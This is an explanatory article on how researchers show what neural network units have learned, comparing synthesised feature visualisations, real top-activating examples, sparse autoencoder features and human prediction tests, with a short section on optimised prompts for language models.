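# Explaining what neural networks have learned: examples, feature visualisation and direct inspection

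## What a network learns, and the ways of showing it to people

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. It is needed because nobody decides what the numbers inside a network should stand for. Engineers choose the network's structure and a training procedure, which then adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the outputs are good enough. A network that learns to name dog breeds may end up with a part that responds to floppy ears, even though nobody labelled ears in the photographs. Researchers have several ways of showing such a part to people, and they disagree about which ones to trust.

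### Units, activations and layers

Image classifiers are the easiest place to start, because a picture can show what they respond to. A classifier takes a photograph and gives a probability for each class on a fixed list. Much of the early work used GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which chooses among 1,000 classes, about a hundred of them breeds of dog. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on ways of displaying a network's internals, explains that GoogLeNet was chosen because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Its parts may therefore look tidier than those of other networks.

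The photograph enters as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Between these numbers and the final probabilities lie the hidden layers, each of which computes new numbers from the layer before. A single neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results, and outputs zero if the total is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The activation measures how strongly the neuron responds. GoogLeNet runs each detector at every position in the image, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a layer as a cube of activations. Two axes of the cube give the position in the image and the third gives the detector. A channel is the slice for one detector at all positions, and it maps where in the photograph that detector responded. Researchers often average this map to get one score for the whole photograph.

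A unit is any part of a network whose response researchers study on its own. In an image network, a unit is usually one channel and sometimes one neuron. Units in the early layers tend to respond to edges and curves, and units in later layers to things like wheels and ears. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced some of the connections in InceptionV1 and found later units that combine earlier ones in sensible ways. For example, a dog-head detector draws on detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

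### Concepts, directions and mixed units

A network can learn concepts that people don't already have, unlike "dog snout". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that stays recognisable from one context to another, whether or not it has a human name. Olah and colleagues give an example of a concept without a name. Some InceptionV1 units respond when one side of a small region holds fine detail and the other side is smooth. In a photograph with a blurred background, such a contrast often marks the edge of an object.

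Concepts often don't have a unit of their own. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to something subtle that the three have in common. A unit like this, which responds strongly to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. A one-phrase description of it will be wrong about a good part of what it does.

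The usual explanation for why a single unit responds to unrelated things is that a network has more concepts to store than it has units, so it spreads them over shared units. This is called the superposition hypothesis. In a simple example, unit A has an activation of 1 for dogs or cars, and unit B has an activation of 1 for cars or boats. Neither unit alone can identify an object, but A + B equals 2 for a car and only 1 for a dog or a boat, while A − B is positive only for a dog, so the two units together can store three concepts. However, a photograph of both a dog and a boat gives the same activations as a car, so the scheme works well only for things that seldom appear together.

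A weighted combination such as A − B defines a direction, which is a list of weights v₁, v₂, … vₙ, one for each unit in a layer. The direction's response to an input is v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ, where the a's are the units' activations. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for every other. Olah and colleagues saw something close to the toy case in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car information over units that mainly respond to dogs.

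Their three claims about networks, including the claim that features correspond to directions, were openly speculative in 2020, and later work has qualified them. Barez and colleagues treat both superposition and the idea that concepts lie along directions as hypotheses. Polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own, and some concepts seem to have a more complicated geometry than a straight line. Treating features as directions is a useful approximation that holds in many cases.

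Finding the right directions is a separate problem, since there are infinitely many to choose from. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few components at a time. Its training penalises two things, the error in the rebuilt activations and the amount of activity among the components:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

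Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ the rebuilt list, f the list of component strengths, S a measure of how much activity f contains, and λ the weight on keeping that activity low. Each component has a direction in the original network, called a sparse autoencoder feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied the method to CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with text. They expanded the 768 activations for each image patch into 24,576 features. One feature, which could fairly be called "Brazil", responds to the skyline of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina.

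Not every feature is so easy to interpret. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call the evidence on how interpretable these features are inconclusive, and they find that the standard measures of interpretability do not correlate with one another. This is only a limited problem for the methods of explanation, since nearly all of them work on units, directions and sparse autoencoder features alike. The quality of an explanation does, however, depend partly on how coherent the unit, direction or feature is.

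### One unit, shown six ways

Imagine a unit that responds to dog snouts, and a person who doesn't know this.

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, uses a synthesised image, which a computer makes by adjusting pixels until a unit in the network responds strongly. For a unit that responds to dogs' snouts, the image might show many wet noses and short muzzles attached to no particular dog. Natural exemplars are the photographs from a large collection that make the unit respond most strongly. Here they would show real dogs, probably close up and facing the camera, and a person looking at them would have to work out that the unit responds to the snout and not the eyes.

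Someone teaching the concept would choose different examples. They might show a dog's face beside the same face with the snout hidden behind a cushion, and add a dog seen from behind, because a learner would probably guess "dogs" first and these pictures rule that out. Examples chosen for their effect on a particular learner are called pedagogical examples.

A heat map colours the regions of one photograph that contributed most to a response, so here the snout would be bright and the grass dark. The scores behind the colours are called attributions. A researcher could also intervene by setting the unit's activation to zero while the network processes a picture of a labrador, and then show the person whether the probability of "labrador" fell. Finally, a person or a language model could write a label such as "dog snouts, mostly from the front".

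The label is the quickest to read and the easiest to search for among thousands of units, but it leaves out the most information. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ slightly in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Labelling each of them "floppy ear" is accurate but omits these differences.

### A unit or a decision, a response or an effect

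These six products do not all answer the same question, and much of the argument in the field comes from treating them as if they did.

Some questions are about what a unit responds to across all the images it might be given. Others are about a single decision, such as why the network called a particular photograph a labrador. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that made synthesised images popular, drew roughly this distinction between its own subject and attribution. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, likewise separate the study of a network's internal processing from explanations of particular decisions for the people who use it. Answering one kind of question can leave the other unanswered. Someone may know exactly what the snout unit responds to without knowing whether it affected how the network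 labelled a certain photograph, since the ears may have determined the label. A heat map that correctly marks the snout in that photograph doesn't show whether the unit also responds to teapots.

The other distinction is between what a unit responds to and what it causes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that becomes active mainly on text about business and financial competition. Increasing the feature's activation, however, moved the model's output towards war. The two findings are consistent because the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A person who saw only the activating text, or only the output, would have missed one of the two subjects.

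Researchers can learn what a unit causes only by changing it and observing the effect. Stevens and colleagues turned down a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's activations for a picture of a blue jay, which were passed to a classifier. The classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers.

The word "cause" has a second use in these debates. A unit affects what comes after it, but something in the image also causes the unit to respond, and that thing may regularly appear with others, as dog snouts do with dog eyes. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Shown the top photographs for a feature, a language model described a bird on a blossoming branch. The team then gave the network a blank white image and added the feature's direction to its activations, and this time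 the model described a tangle of thin branches with berries. Apparently the feature responded to the branches, and the bird just happened to be in the photographs with them. When advocates of synthesised images say that their method separates causes from correlates, they mean causes of the unit's response, and this claim can be true even if nobody knows what the unit does next.

### The two-choice prediction task

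An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers needed a test that a person could fail. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) built one in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and many later experiments have copied it.

In the usual form of the task, a participant sees nine reference images on one side of the screen that activate a unit strongly, and nine on the other that activate it weakly. The experimenter varies whether the references are synthesised images or photographs. In the middle are two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant picks the strong one and rates their confidence from one to three. Guessing scores 50%. A participant who knew the answer in six trials out of ten and guessed the rest would score about 80%, so scores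 make participants' understanding look a little better than it is.

The task requires no jargon or words for the concept, it has a right answer, and it allows a fair comparison between two kinds of picture for the same unit. It is also cheap enough to run at scale. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks.

This test measures something narrower than understanding, though. In the easiest version, the two new photographs come from the extremes of the unit's range. For the snout unit, they might show a beagle's face and a bus. Participants who think the unit responds to dogs, to animals or to brown things will all choose the beagle and score full marks. Experimenters can make the task harder by choosing photographs with less extreme activations, which comes closer to testing whether participants know the unit's ordinary behaviour.

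Participants can also succeed by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what excites it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, presumably because they could infer from the weak references what the unit did not respond to. This shortcut matters most when comparing networks, because it raises scores by different amounts on different networks. Colin and colleagues prefer two other tasks, in which people click where in a new image they expect a feature to respond, or describe the feature in their own words.

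Neither these tasks nor the two-choice task touches on what a unit causes. All of them test predictions about its responses.

### Where the approaches disagree

The most direct dispute is over whether synthesised images or photographs better help people predict a unit's response. Synthesised images contain only what the optimisation put there to excite the unit. Photographs contain much else, but people are used to looking at them.

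*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation shows what causes a network to respond, while a photograph may show only things that usually appear alongside the cause. Critics reply that raw optimisation produces noise, that designers add constraints until the result looks readable, and that these constraints may produce some of what people admire in the picture. The disagreement is about faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network does, as opposed to how convincing it looks.

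Synthesised images and top photographs both show a unit at or near its maximum activation, a weakness that their advocates rate very differently. Borowski and colleagues note the worry that such images may miss whatever excites a unit to, say, 70% of its maximum, and a unit may be well below that level most of the time. Experiments can test whether the images that excite a unit most are clear examples of what it ordinarily responds to or misleading exaggerations.

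Learners bring their own expectations, so advocates of teaching sets doubt that the strongest examples are the best ones for them. They are more doubtful when the learner doesn't share the network's concept or judgement. It is still unclear how far a well-chosen set of examples can help a person understand an idea they have no word for.

Another practical question is whether any of these methods helps people decide if a network's answer is right, or find out why it keeps going wrong. In principle, heat maps, interventions and written descriptions should help most, because they can give information about a particular decision or a unit's effects. But a person can predict a unit's responses very well and still be no better at catching the network's mistakes.

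## The case for synthesised images

If the photographs that most activate a unit all show a bird on a branch, more photographs of the same kind won't reveal whether it responds to the bird or the branch. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) use this example in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* to explain why a researcher might make an image instead of looking for one. They add that even a huge collection holds a tiny share of all possible images, so it may not include the most informative one.

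The idea of looking for images that excite a single unit comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. They could only try one image after another. Someone studying an artificial network can instead use calculus to find the change to an image that would most increase a unit's response.

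### The algorithm

Activation maximisation starts with an image of random pixels, x₀. The researcher runs it through the network, reads off the activation f(x₀), and computes the gradient, which is a list of how fast the activation would rise if each pixel value rose a little. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂f(xₜ)/∂xₜ

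The researcher repeats this small step, of size ε, until the activation reaches a target or the planned number of steps is complete. The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps each.

The picture depends on the choice of f. If f is a single neuron, the pattern forms at that neuron's position in the image, but if f is a whole channel, the pattern can form anywhere, often many times. The psychedelic DeepDream pictures of 2015 came from using the sum of the squared activations in an entire layer as f, which strengthens whatever the layer already responds to.

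For an output class there are two candidates. A classifier first computes a raw score zₖ for each class, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Optimising an image can raise the probability of "labrador" by raising the labrador score, or logit, or by lowering all the others, which is often easier. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising logits gives better pictures, possibly for this reason. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image with a high logit for "hartebeest" will probably also have a high logit for "impala", a similar antelope, so it may not show what is distinctive about either. They favour the logarithm of the probability, which rewards a high score for the chosen class relative to the rest and is easier to optimise than the probability itself.

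### Why the raw result is noise

The algorithm produces fine-grained static when run exactly as described. Nguyen and colleagues show an image with no recognisable pepper that CaffeNet, an early classifier, labels "bell pepper".

The noise arises partly because an image contains so many numbers, about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the optimiser nudges each one in the direction that most raises the activation, the tiny gains add up to a very large activation without any shape appearing. Adversarial examples work in much the same way. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a network label a school bus an "ostrich". The network's structure adds to the noise, since many layers move across the image two or more pixels at a time, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

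The static is not a failure of the optimisation, because the unit really does respond to it. It is a correct answer to an unhelpful question, namely which of all possible arrays of pixels excites the unit most. People usually want to know which recognisable images do, so researchers change the objective:

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is a penalty, called a regulariser, that is large for unnatural images, and λ sets its weight. Nobody has a formula for "looks like a photograph", so every R is an approximation, and most research on feature visualisation has been about finding better ones.

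### What each remedy does

The simplest penalties act on fine detail. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises static more than smooth areas. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress detail that belongs in the image, such as sharp edges and fur.

Another remedy is to transform the image at random. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep getting stronger. Static depends on each pixel lining up with particular weights, so a shift of one pixel ruins it, but a snout is still recognisable after the same shift. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

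Another remedy changes how the program stores the image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, but plain gradient ascent adjusts each pixel separately. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad to narrow. If the program adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, and rescales them so that all frequencies have equal energy, broad shapes form sooner and static forms later. A similar correction handles the correlations between red, green and blue. These changes alter the optimiser's path, and so perhaps which of many good images it reaches, but they do not rule out any image or change which images score best.

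These recipes worked on GoogLeNet but failed on later, deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason by averaging the Fourier spectra of images synthesised for a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a series of patches. These images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do, unlike images synthesised for older networks.

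Their method, MACO, removes the problem by fixing every wave's magnitude at the average for real photographs and optimising only the phases. A wave's magnitude is its strength, and its phase determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the optimiser can still produce any shape needed, but it cannot strengthen the waves that create static. MACO has no λ to tune and needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

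Fel and colleagues then showed the images to classifiers that had played no part in making them. One, VGG16, assigned the intended class to 90% of the MACO images made for a ResNet and to 20% of those made with the older Fourier method. MACO also helped people more in their study with 174 participants, though how much any synthesised image helps is disputed more broadly. Removing the cropping and the noise raised the average class score from about 5 to almost 12 but made the images less like photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues also warn that if a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate image of it may need a different spectrum from the one MACO imposes.

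Learned priors constrain the image most. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator, a second network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The optimiser adjusts the code rather than the pixels, so it can reach only pictures that the generator can draw. The results look much more like photographs, but it is harder to tell which details come from the generator and which from the network being studied. A generator trained on photographs of birds on branches may add a branch even if the network being studied does not respond to branches. Nguyen and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that their generator could also draw blurred, cut-up and wrongly coloured images, so it did not force everything to look normal.

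### From free optimisation to dataset search

*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a spectrum. At one end, the optimiser can use any pixels, and it produces static that activates the unit but has little to do with the network's normal use. At the other end, the researcher searches a dataset, which limits the images to real photographs. These are realistic, but if the photographs show birds on branches, the researcher may not be able to tell which of the two the unit responds to. Each step towards realism makes the image easier to interpret but slightly increases the risk that something in it came from the constraint.

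Nguyen and colleagues give this a mathematical form by treating synthesis as sampling from a probability distribution. Each step has three parts:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image towards images that excite the chosen unit y, the ε₂ term towards images that are likely in general, and the noise adds variety. Without a regulariser, p(x) is the same for every image, including static. Penalising extreme pixel values amounts to making p(x) a bell curve centred on the average image. A generator gives a much richer p(x), learned from data.

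Every synthesised image depends on an assumption about which images are likely, even if its makers don't state one. Critics treat this as a weakness of synthesis, although photographs depend on such an assumption too. Their p(x) is determined by what people chose to photograph and what someone then chose to collect. With synthesis, researchers can change the assumption and see which parts of the image stay the same.

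### Causes and correlates

The main argument for synthesis, made by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert in *Feature Visualization*, is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely correlates with the causes. The argument relies on a pattern appearing in a synthesised image only if it raises the activation.

"Feature Visualization" compares photographs that strongly activate a unit with images synthesised to activate it. One unit's photographs suggest that it detects baseballs, but its synthesised image suggests that it detects stripes, like the stitching on the ball. Another unit's photographs suggest animal faces, but its synthesised image suggests snouts. If the synthesised images show what these units detect, the first should respond to stripes without a ball, and the second should barely respond to a face whose snout is hidden.

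The argument is strongest for lightly regularised images. Under a strong prior, a pattern can also appear because it makes the picture more natural, so its presence is much weaker evidence of what excites the unit. Even without a prior, the argument covers only what can excite the unit, and static can do that too. The side-by-side pictures make the claim plausible, but the experiments that test it come later.

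Better support comes from cases where researchers tested a fault that a synthesised image had suggested. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network that writes captions for photographs. Images synthesised to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" contained branches but no birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still reported a bird. They also synthesised videos for a network that recognises activities, and the frames looked unrelated to one another. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network gave much the same labels, so it apparently ignored the order of events.

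In each case, the synthesised image suggested the follow-up experiment, which then provided the proof. Photographs might not have done so, since nearly every photograph with that caption would have had a bird in it.

In a third case, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on images with scrambled colour channels, a bug that a programming mistake might cause. The classifier's accuracy and heat maps would probably not have revealed the problem, but the synthesised images came out in the scrambled colours. This is a good argument for synthesis when the training data is unavailable or nobody is sure what it looked like.

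### Several images for one unit

A single optimised image can mislead because it shows only one of the things that excite a unit. Restarting from different noise often produces nearly the same image. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by optimising several images at once and adding a diversity term that favours differences between them.

The term compares the images by style, using an idea from software that repaints photographs in the manner of an artist. For each image the program builds a table G, in which the entry Gᵢⱼ measures how strongly channels i and j respond in the same places:

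Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of i at a position) × (activation of j at that position)

The sum runs over all positions. The program then treats each table as one long list of numbers and penalises similarity between the lists:

diversity = − Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), over all pairs of different images a and b

Here cos is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Each image must still excite the unit, so the optimiser has to find different ways of doing it.

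Unit 143 in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers appears to detect the texture of fur. Its ordinary synthesised image has eyes and downward curves, so a person who saw that image alone would reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The images synthesised with the diversity term all have the texture of fur, but some have no eyes and one has upward curves. The photographs that activate the unit also support the broader reading, and include one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

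Synthesising diverse images can also reveal that a unit is polysemantic. For unit 55, the cat-and-car unit, the images show cats, foxes and cars, a range that a single image could not represent.

The diversity term pushes images to differ, which can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, and may divide a concept in unnatural ways. One unit responds to balls of all kinds. A person might want separate pictures of footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, but nothing in the term favours that division. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also checked their reading of the fur unit against photographs. They recommend synthesis for forming hypotheses that real images can then test, a more modest claim than the one their critics usually attack.

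### Mapping a whole layer

Units seldom respond alone, so a gallery with one image per unit leaves out the combinations that the network uses. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, tried to show these combinations for InceptionV1. They fed it a million photographs and, at one random position in each, recorded a list of the activations of all the units in a layer. They used a standard algorithm to place the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell, and synthesised an image to match each average.

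In the resulting atlas, animal heads gradually give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground, then beaches and open water. Carter and colleagues also calculated which classes each cell supports. In a middle layer, cells that show windows, cranes and water support "fireboat". The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly, and the water cells help the network tell the two apart.

The atlas also led to some odd predictions. Among the cells that favour "great white shark" over "grey whale", one seemed to show a shark's teeth and pink mouth along with the red stitching of a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the network classified it as "baseball". They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the classification to the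 intended class about two times in five, or about half the time when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph.

These were selected examples on one network, and Carter and colleagues say they found nothing to exploit in other comparisons. Still, people used synthesised images to predict specific, rather silly mistakes, and were often right. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* presents the technique as a way to find AI's weaknesses and investigate its failures, which people need as AI moves into sensitive settings.

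An atlas covers only activations that the chosen photographs produced, so it loses some of the freedom of synthesis. Its layout also depends on the mapping algorithm's settings and the grid size, and averaging within a cell can hide a rare but important pattern.

### Using real activations as a target

Researchers developing more recent methods accept that they need some model of real images and try to choose a good one. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image so that its channel responses in several layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. The references are either random images from a class or the image patches that most strongly activate a hidden unit. This removes the repeated patterns common in older synthesised images, because an image with forty eyes would produce more strong eye responses than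 the references do.

The program compares two spreads by sorting each one and pairing largest with largest, second largest with second largest, and so on. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 3, 0 and 1 in the synthesised image and 2, 5 and 0 in the reference. The targets are then 5, 0 and 2, and the loss is the average squared difference, (4 + 0 + 1)/3. The loss doesn't depend on where the values occur in the reference, so the optimiser doesn't simply copy a photograph.

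Matching the activations of real photographs could easily bring back the correlates that synthesis was meant to remove. If the photographs for a beak unit all contain grass, the picture would contain grass too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, so that grass counts for little if the beak unit doesn't use it. The picture can still mislead if the relevance scores are inaccurate.

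Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, which had no role in making the images, to classify pictures made for a ResNet. It identified the correct class for 67% of the VITAL images and 13% of the MACO images, compared with 69% of real photographs. The comparison somewhat favours VITAL, which worked from photographs of the class, whereas MACO used only an average spectrum. It still shows that legible pictures are possible on modern networks, and VITAL's advantage held for all five networks tested. The study's 58 human participants also rated VITAL's pictures more highly. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a class image and two to three minutes to make one for a hidden unit.

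*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic objection to the older methods: they look for the single best image, which can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a real run will have about 60. Similarly, the image that maximises f(x) − λR(x) may be unlike nearly all the images that excite the unit.

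They propose describing a feature by a whole distribution of images, q. It should stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p, while the average activation of the feature, s(x), reaches a chosen level. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution has a simple form:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

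When β is 0, these are ordinary images. As β rises, images that excite the feature become steadily more common, with no cut-off. A search for top photographs does impose a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues show that for rare features, most of the photographs selected may be only just above the cut-off, so a small change in it can replace many of the examples.

The new method draws samples from q using a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, computes how to change it so that the feature responds more, and adjusts the process slightly in that direction. A test compared this method with MACO on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision network, with each method set to reach about the same activation. Human raters used a four-point scale to judge how clearly a set of images conveyed one idea, and gave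 the new method 2.9 and MACO 1.9.

The activations were matched, so the clearer images weren't clearer simply because they activated the feature less. But a diffusion model can make clear pictures of almost anything, so, as with earlier learned priors, grass in an image may come from the feature or from what the diffusion model learned about meadows. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. Their improvement is to make p an explicit part of the method, so another researcher can replace it. The sampling is slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimisation.

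### Current uses

Researchers still use the older method, now often on sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise, penalises total variation and large pixel values, and applies random transformations, much as researchers did in 2017. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends synthesis to the features of image generators. Researchers could already increase such a feature's activation and watch the generated image change, but that shows only the feature's effects, not what activates it.

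Medicine is a harder test, because the pictures have to make sense to specialists. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer that classifies stained tissue. They synthesised an image for each class and asked four pathologists to name the tissue. Several classes were easy to recognise. The images for fat had large empty bubbles, as fat tissue does under a microscope, and those for lymphocytes were packed with small dark nuclei.

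Agreement among the pathologists was weaker overall. Gustav and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On nine types of colorectal tissue, kappa was 0.75 for real images, 0.31 for synthesised ones and 0.58 for atlas images. For cancer atlases, it ranged from 0.82 with a few broad categories to 0.11 with eleven fine ones.

Gustav and colleagues argue that the blurring in the atlases reflects real similarity between the diseases, since experts also disagree more about real images of the finer categories. That is plausible for cancers that look alike under a microscope, but it doesn't explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31, where the tissues were the same and only the images had changed. Gustav and colleagues recommend treating the images as exploratory summaries of what the network has learned, not as causal explanations of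 its decisions, which seems right given these figures.

### Optimised prompts for language models

The same idea applies to text in principle, by searching for the prompt that most activates a neuron in a language model, but it is much harder in practice. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a token such as "dog" can't be changed slightly. Researchers can optimise the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the results fall between real tokens, and rounding to the nearest one can remove most of the activation. A prompt optimised only for activation is also gibberish, the text equivalent of static in an image.

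Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, got around both problems with a method that resembles breeding. They score a prompt t by

f(t) − λ · (average surprise of its tokens)

where a token's surprise is high if a language model gives it a low probability after the tokens before it. The program keeps eight prompts of twelve tokens, each with its own value of λ. In each round it uses the gradient only to make a shortlist of promising replacements for every position. It then makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, runs them all through the model, and keeps the best prompt for each λ. After 300 rounds the researcher has a range of prompts, from fluent ones that excite the neuron moderately to garbled ones that excite it strongly.

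A good example is a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Optimised prompts showed that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo", to the misspelling "exmaple", and especially to combinations of such phrases, like "ie example, if". Optimised prompts about as fluent as ordinary text produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages in 500 million tokens of training data, on a scale where the strongest prompt scored about 10. Someone who looked only at real text would probably have missed the combinations, which suggest that the neuron may add up evidence from several phrases.

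Other results were less impressive. Sixty runs on this neuron from different starting points reached maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5, the neuron responds to many things unrelated to examples, so a single run can miss its main subject completely. The strongest prompts for another neuron mixed list numbers, words for components and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not say what that neuron does. When they tested random directions instead of neurons and allowed only fluent prompts, searching 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than optimisation.

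Using real text is also faster when there are many neurons to study, because one pass through a dataset covers all of them, while optimisation takes about 200 seconds per run. Optimised prompts can reveal inputs that nobody has written yet, which matter most to people looking for ways a model could go wrong.

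## The case for real examples

A researcher can look for an input that a unit responds to strongly instead of making one. The researcher runs a large collection of photographs or texts through the network, ranks them by how strongly the unit responds, and shows people the top ones.

### Finding the examples

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, treated a single unit as if it were an object detector. They ran it on about 10 million rectangular regions of photographs and sorted the regions by activation. They then removed overlapping crops of the same object, which would otherwise have filled the list, and displayed the top regions. One unit responded to people, another to text, and others to grids of dots or reflections on shiny surfaces.

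Borowski and colleagues used whole photographs from the 50,000-image validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They cropped each one to a central square and ranked the photographs by the channel's average activation. They then split the top of the ranking into ten bands and drew one photograph from each band for every participant, so that no single photograph would decide the result.

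A viewer also needs to know which part of a photograph the unit responded to. Girshick and colleagues outlined the unit's receptive field, the area of the picture that can affect its activation. For units late in their network, this area covered about three quarters of the picture, so the outline helped only a little. A small crop is more precise, but it can leave out surroundings that also mattered. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore saves each feature's top 50 image patches together with the full photographs they came from, so a viewer can see both the strut and the biplane. For text, researchers usually colour each word by how strongly the feature responds to it.

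Many researchers add examples from lower in the ranking. Those from the bottom help to rule out explanations of what excites a unit. If the top photographs for a snout unit all show dogs on grass, and the bottom ones include empty lawns, then grass alone does not excite the unit. Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted a unit's responses better when they saw both ends of the ranking, and three participants said that the low-activation images had mattered a lot to their decisions. The experiment used activations from before the step that turns negative values into zero, so the bottom photographs were those that pushed the unit furthest below zero, which made them more informative than random ones. After that step, thousands of unrelated photographs may tie at zero, and a viewer would probably learn more from a near miss, such as a fox's face, than from any of them.

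Examples that activate a feature moderately show how far its concept extends. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The passages that activated one feature most strongly nearly all referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, while those that activated it less strongly included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. For each of four features, another model graded how well about 1,000 activating passages matched the feature's description, and the passages with strong activations matched better than those with weak ones. This might be because the features respond weakly to related ideas, or because the descriptions are slightly wrong.

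### What real examples offer

The main advantage of real examples is that they resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Someone who wants to know how a classifier handles photographs can look at photographs, without working out what a synthesised pattern would correspond to in one. Photographs also seem to take less effort to interpret. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study called the synthesised images exhausting, and participants generally predicted responses better from photographs.

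Real examples can also show variety without a diversity term. *Feature Visualization* concedes that dataset examples have "a big advantage" here, because a researcher can look across the whole range of activations. Girshick and colleagues chose not to average their top regions, because averaging would have blended the different kinds of thing that activated a unit. The advantage depends on showing enough examples. If a unit responds to cats and cars but slightly more to cats, the top nine photographs may all show cats.

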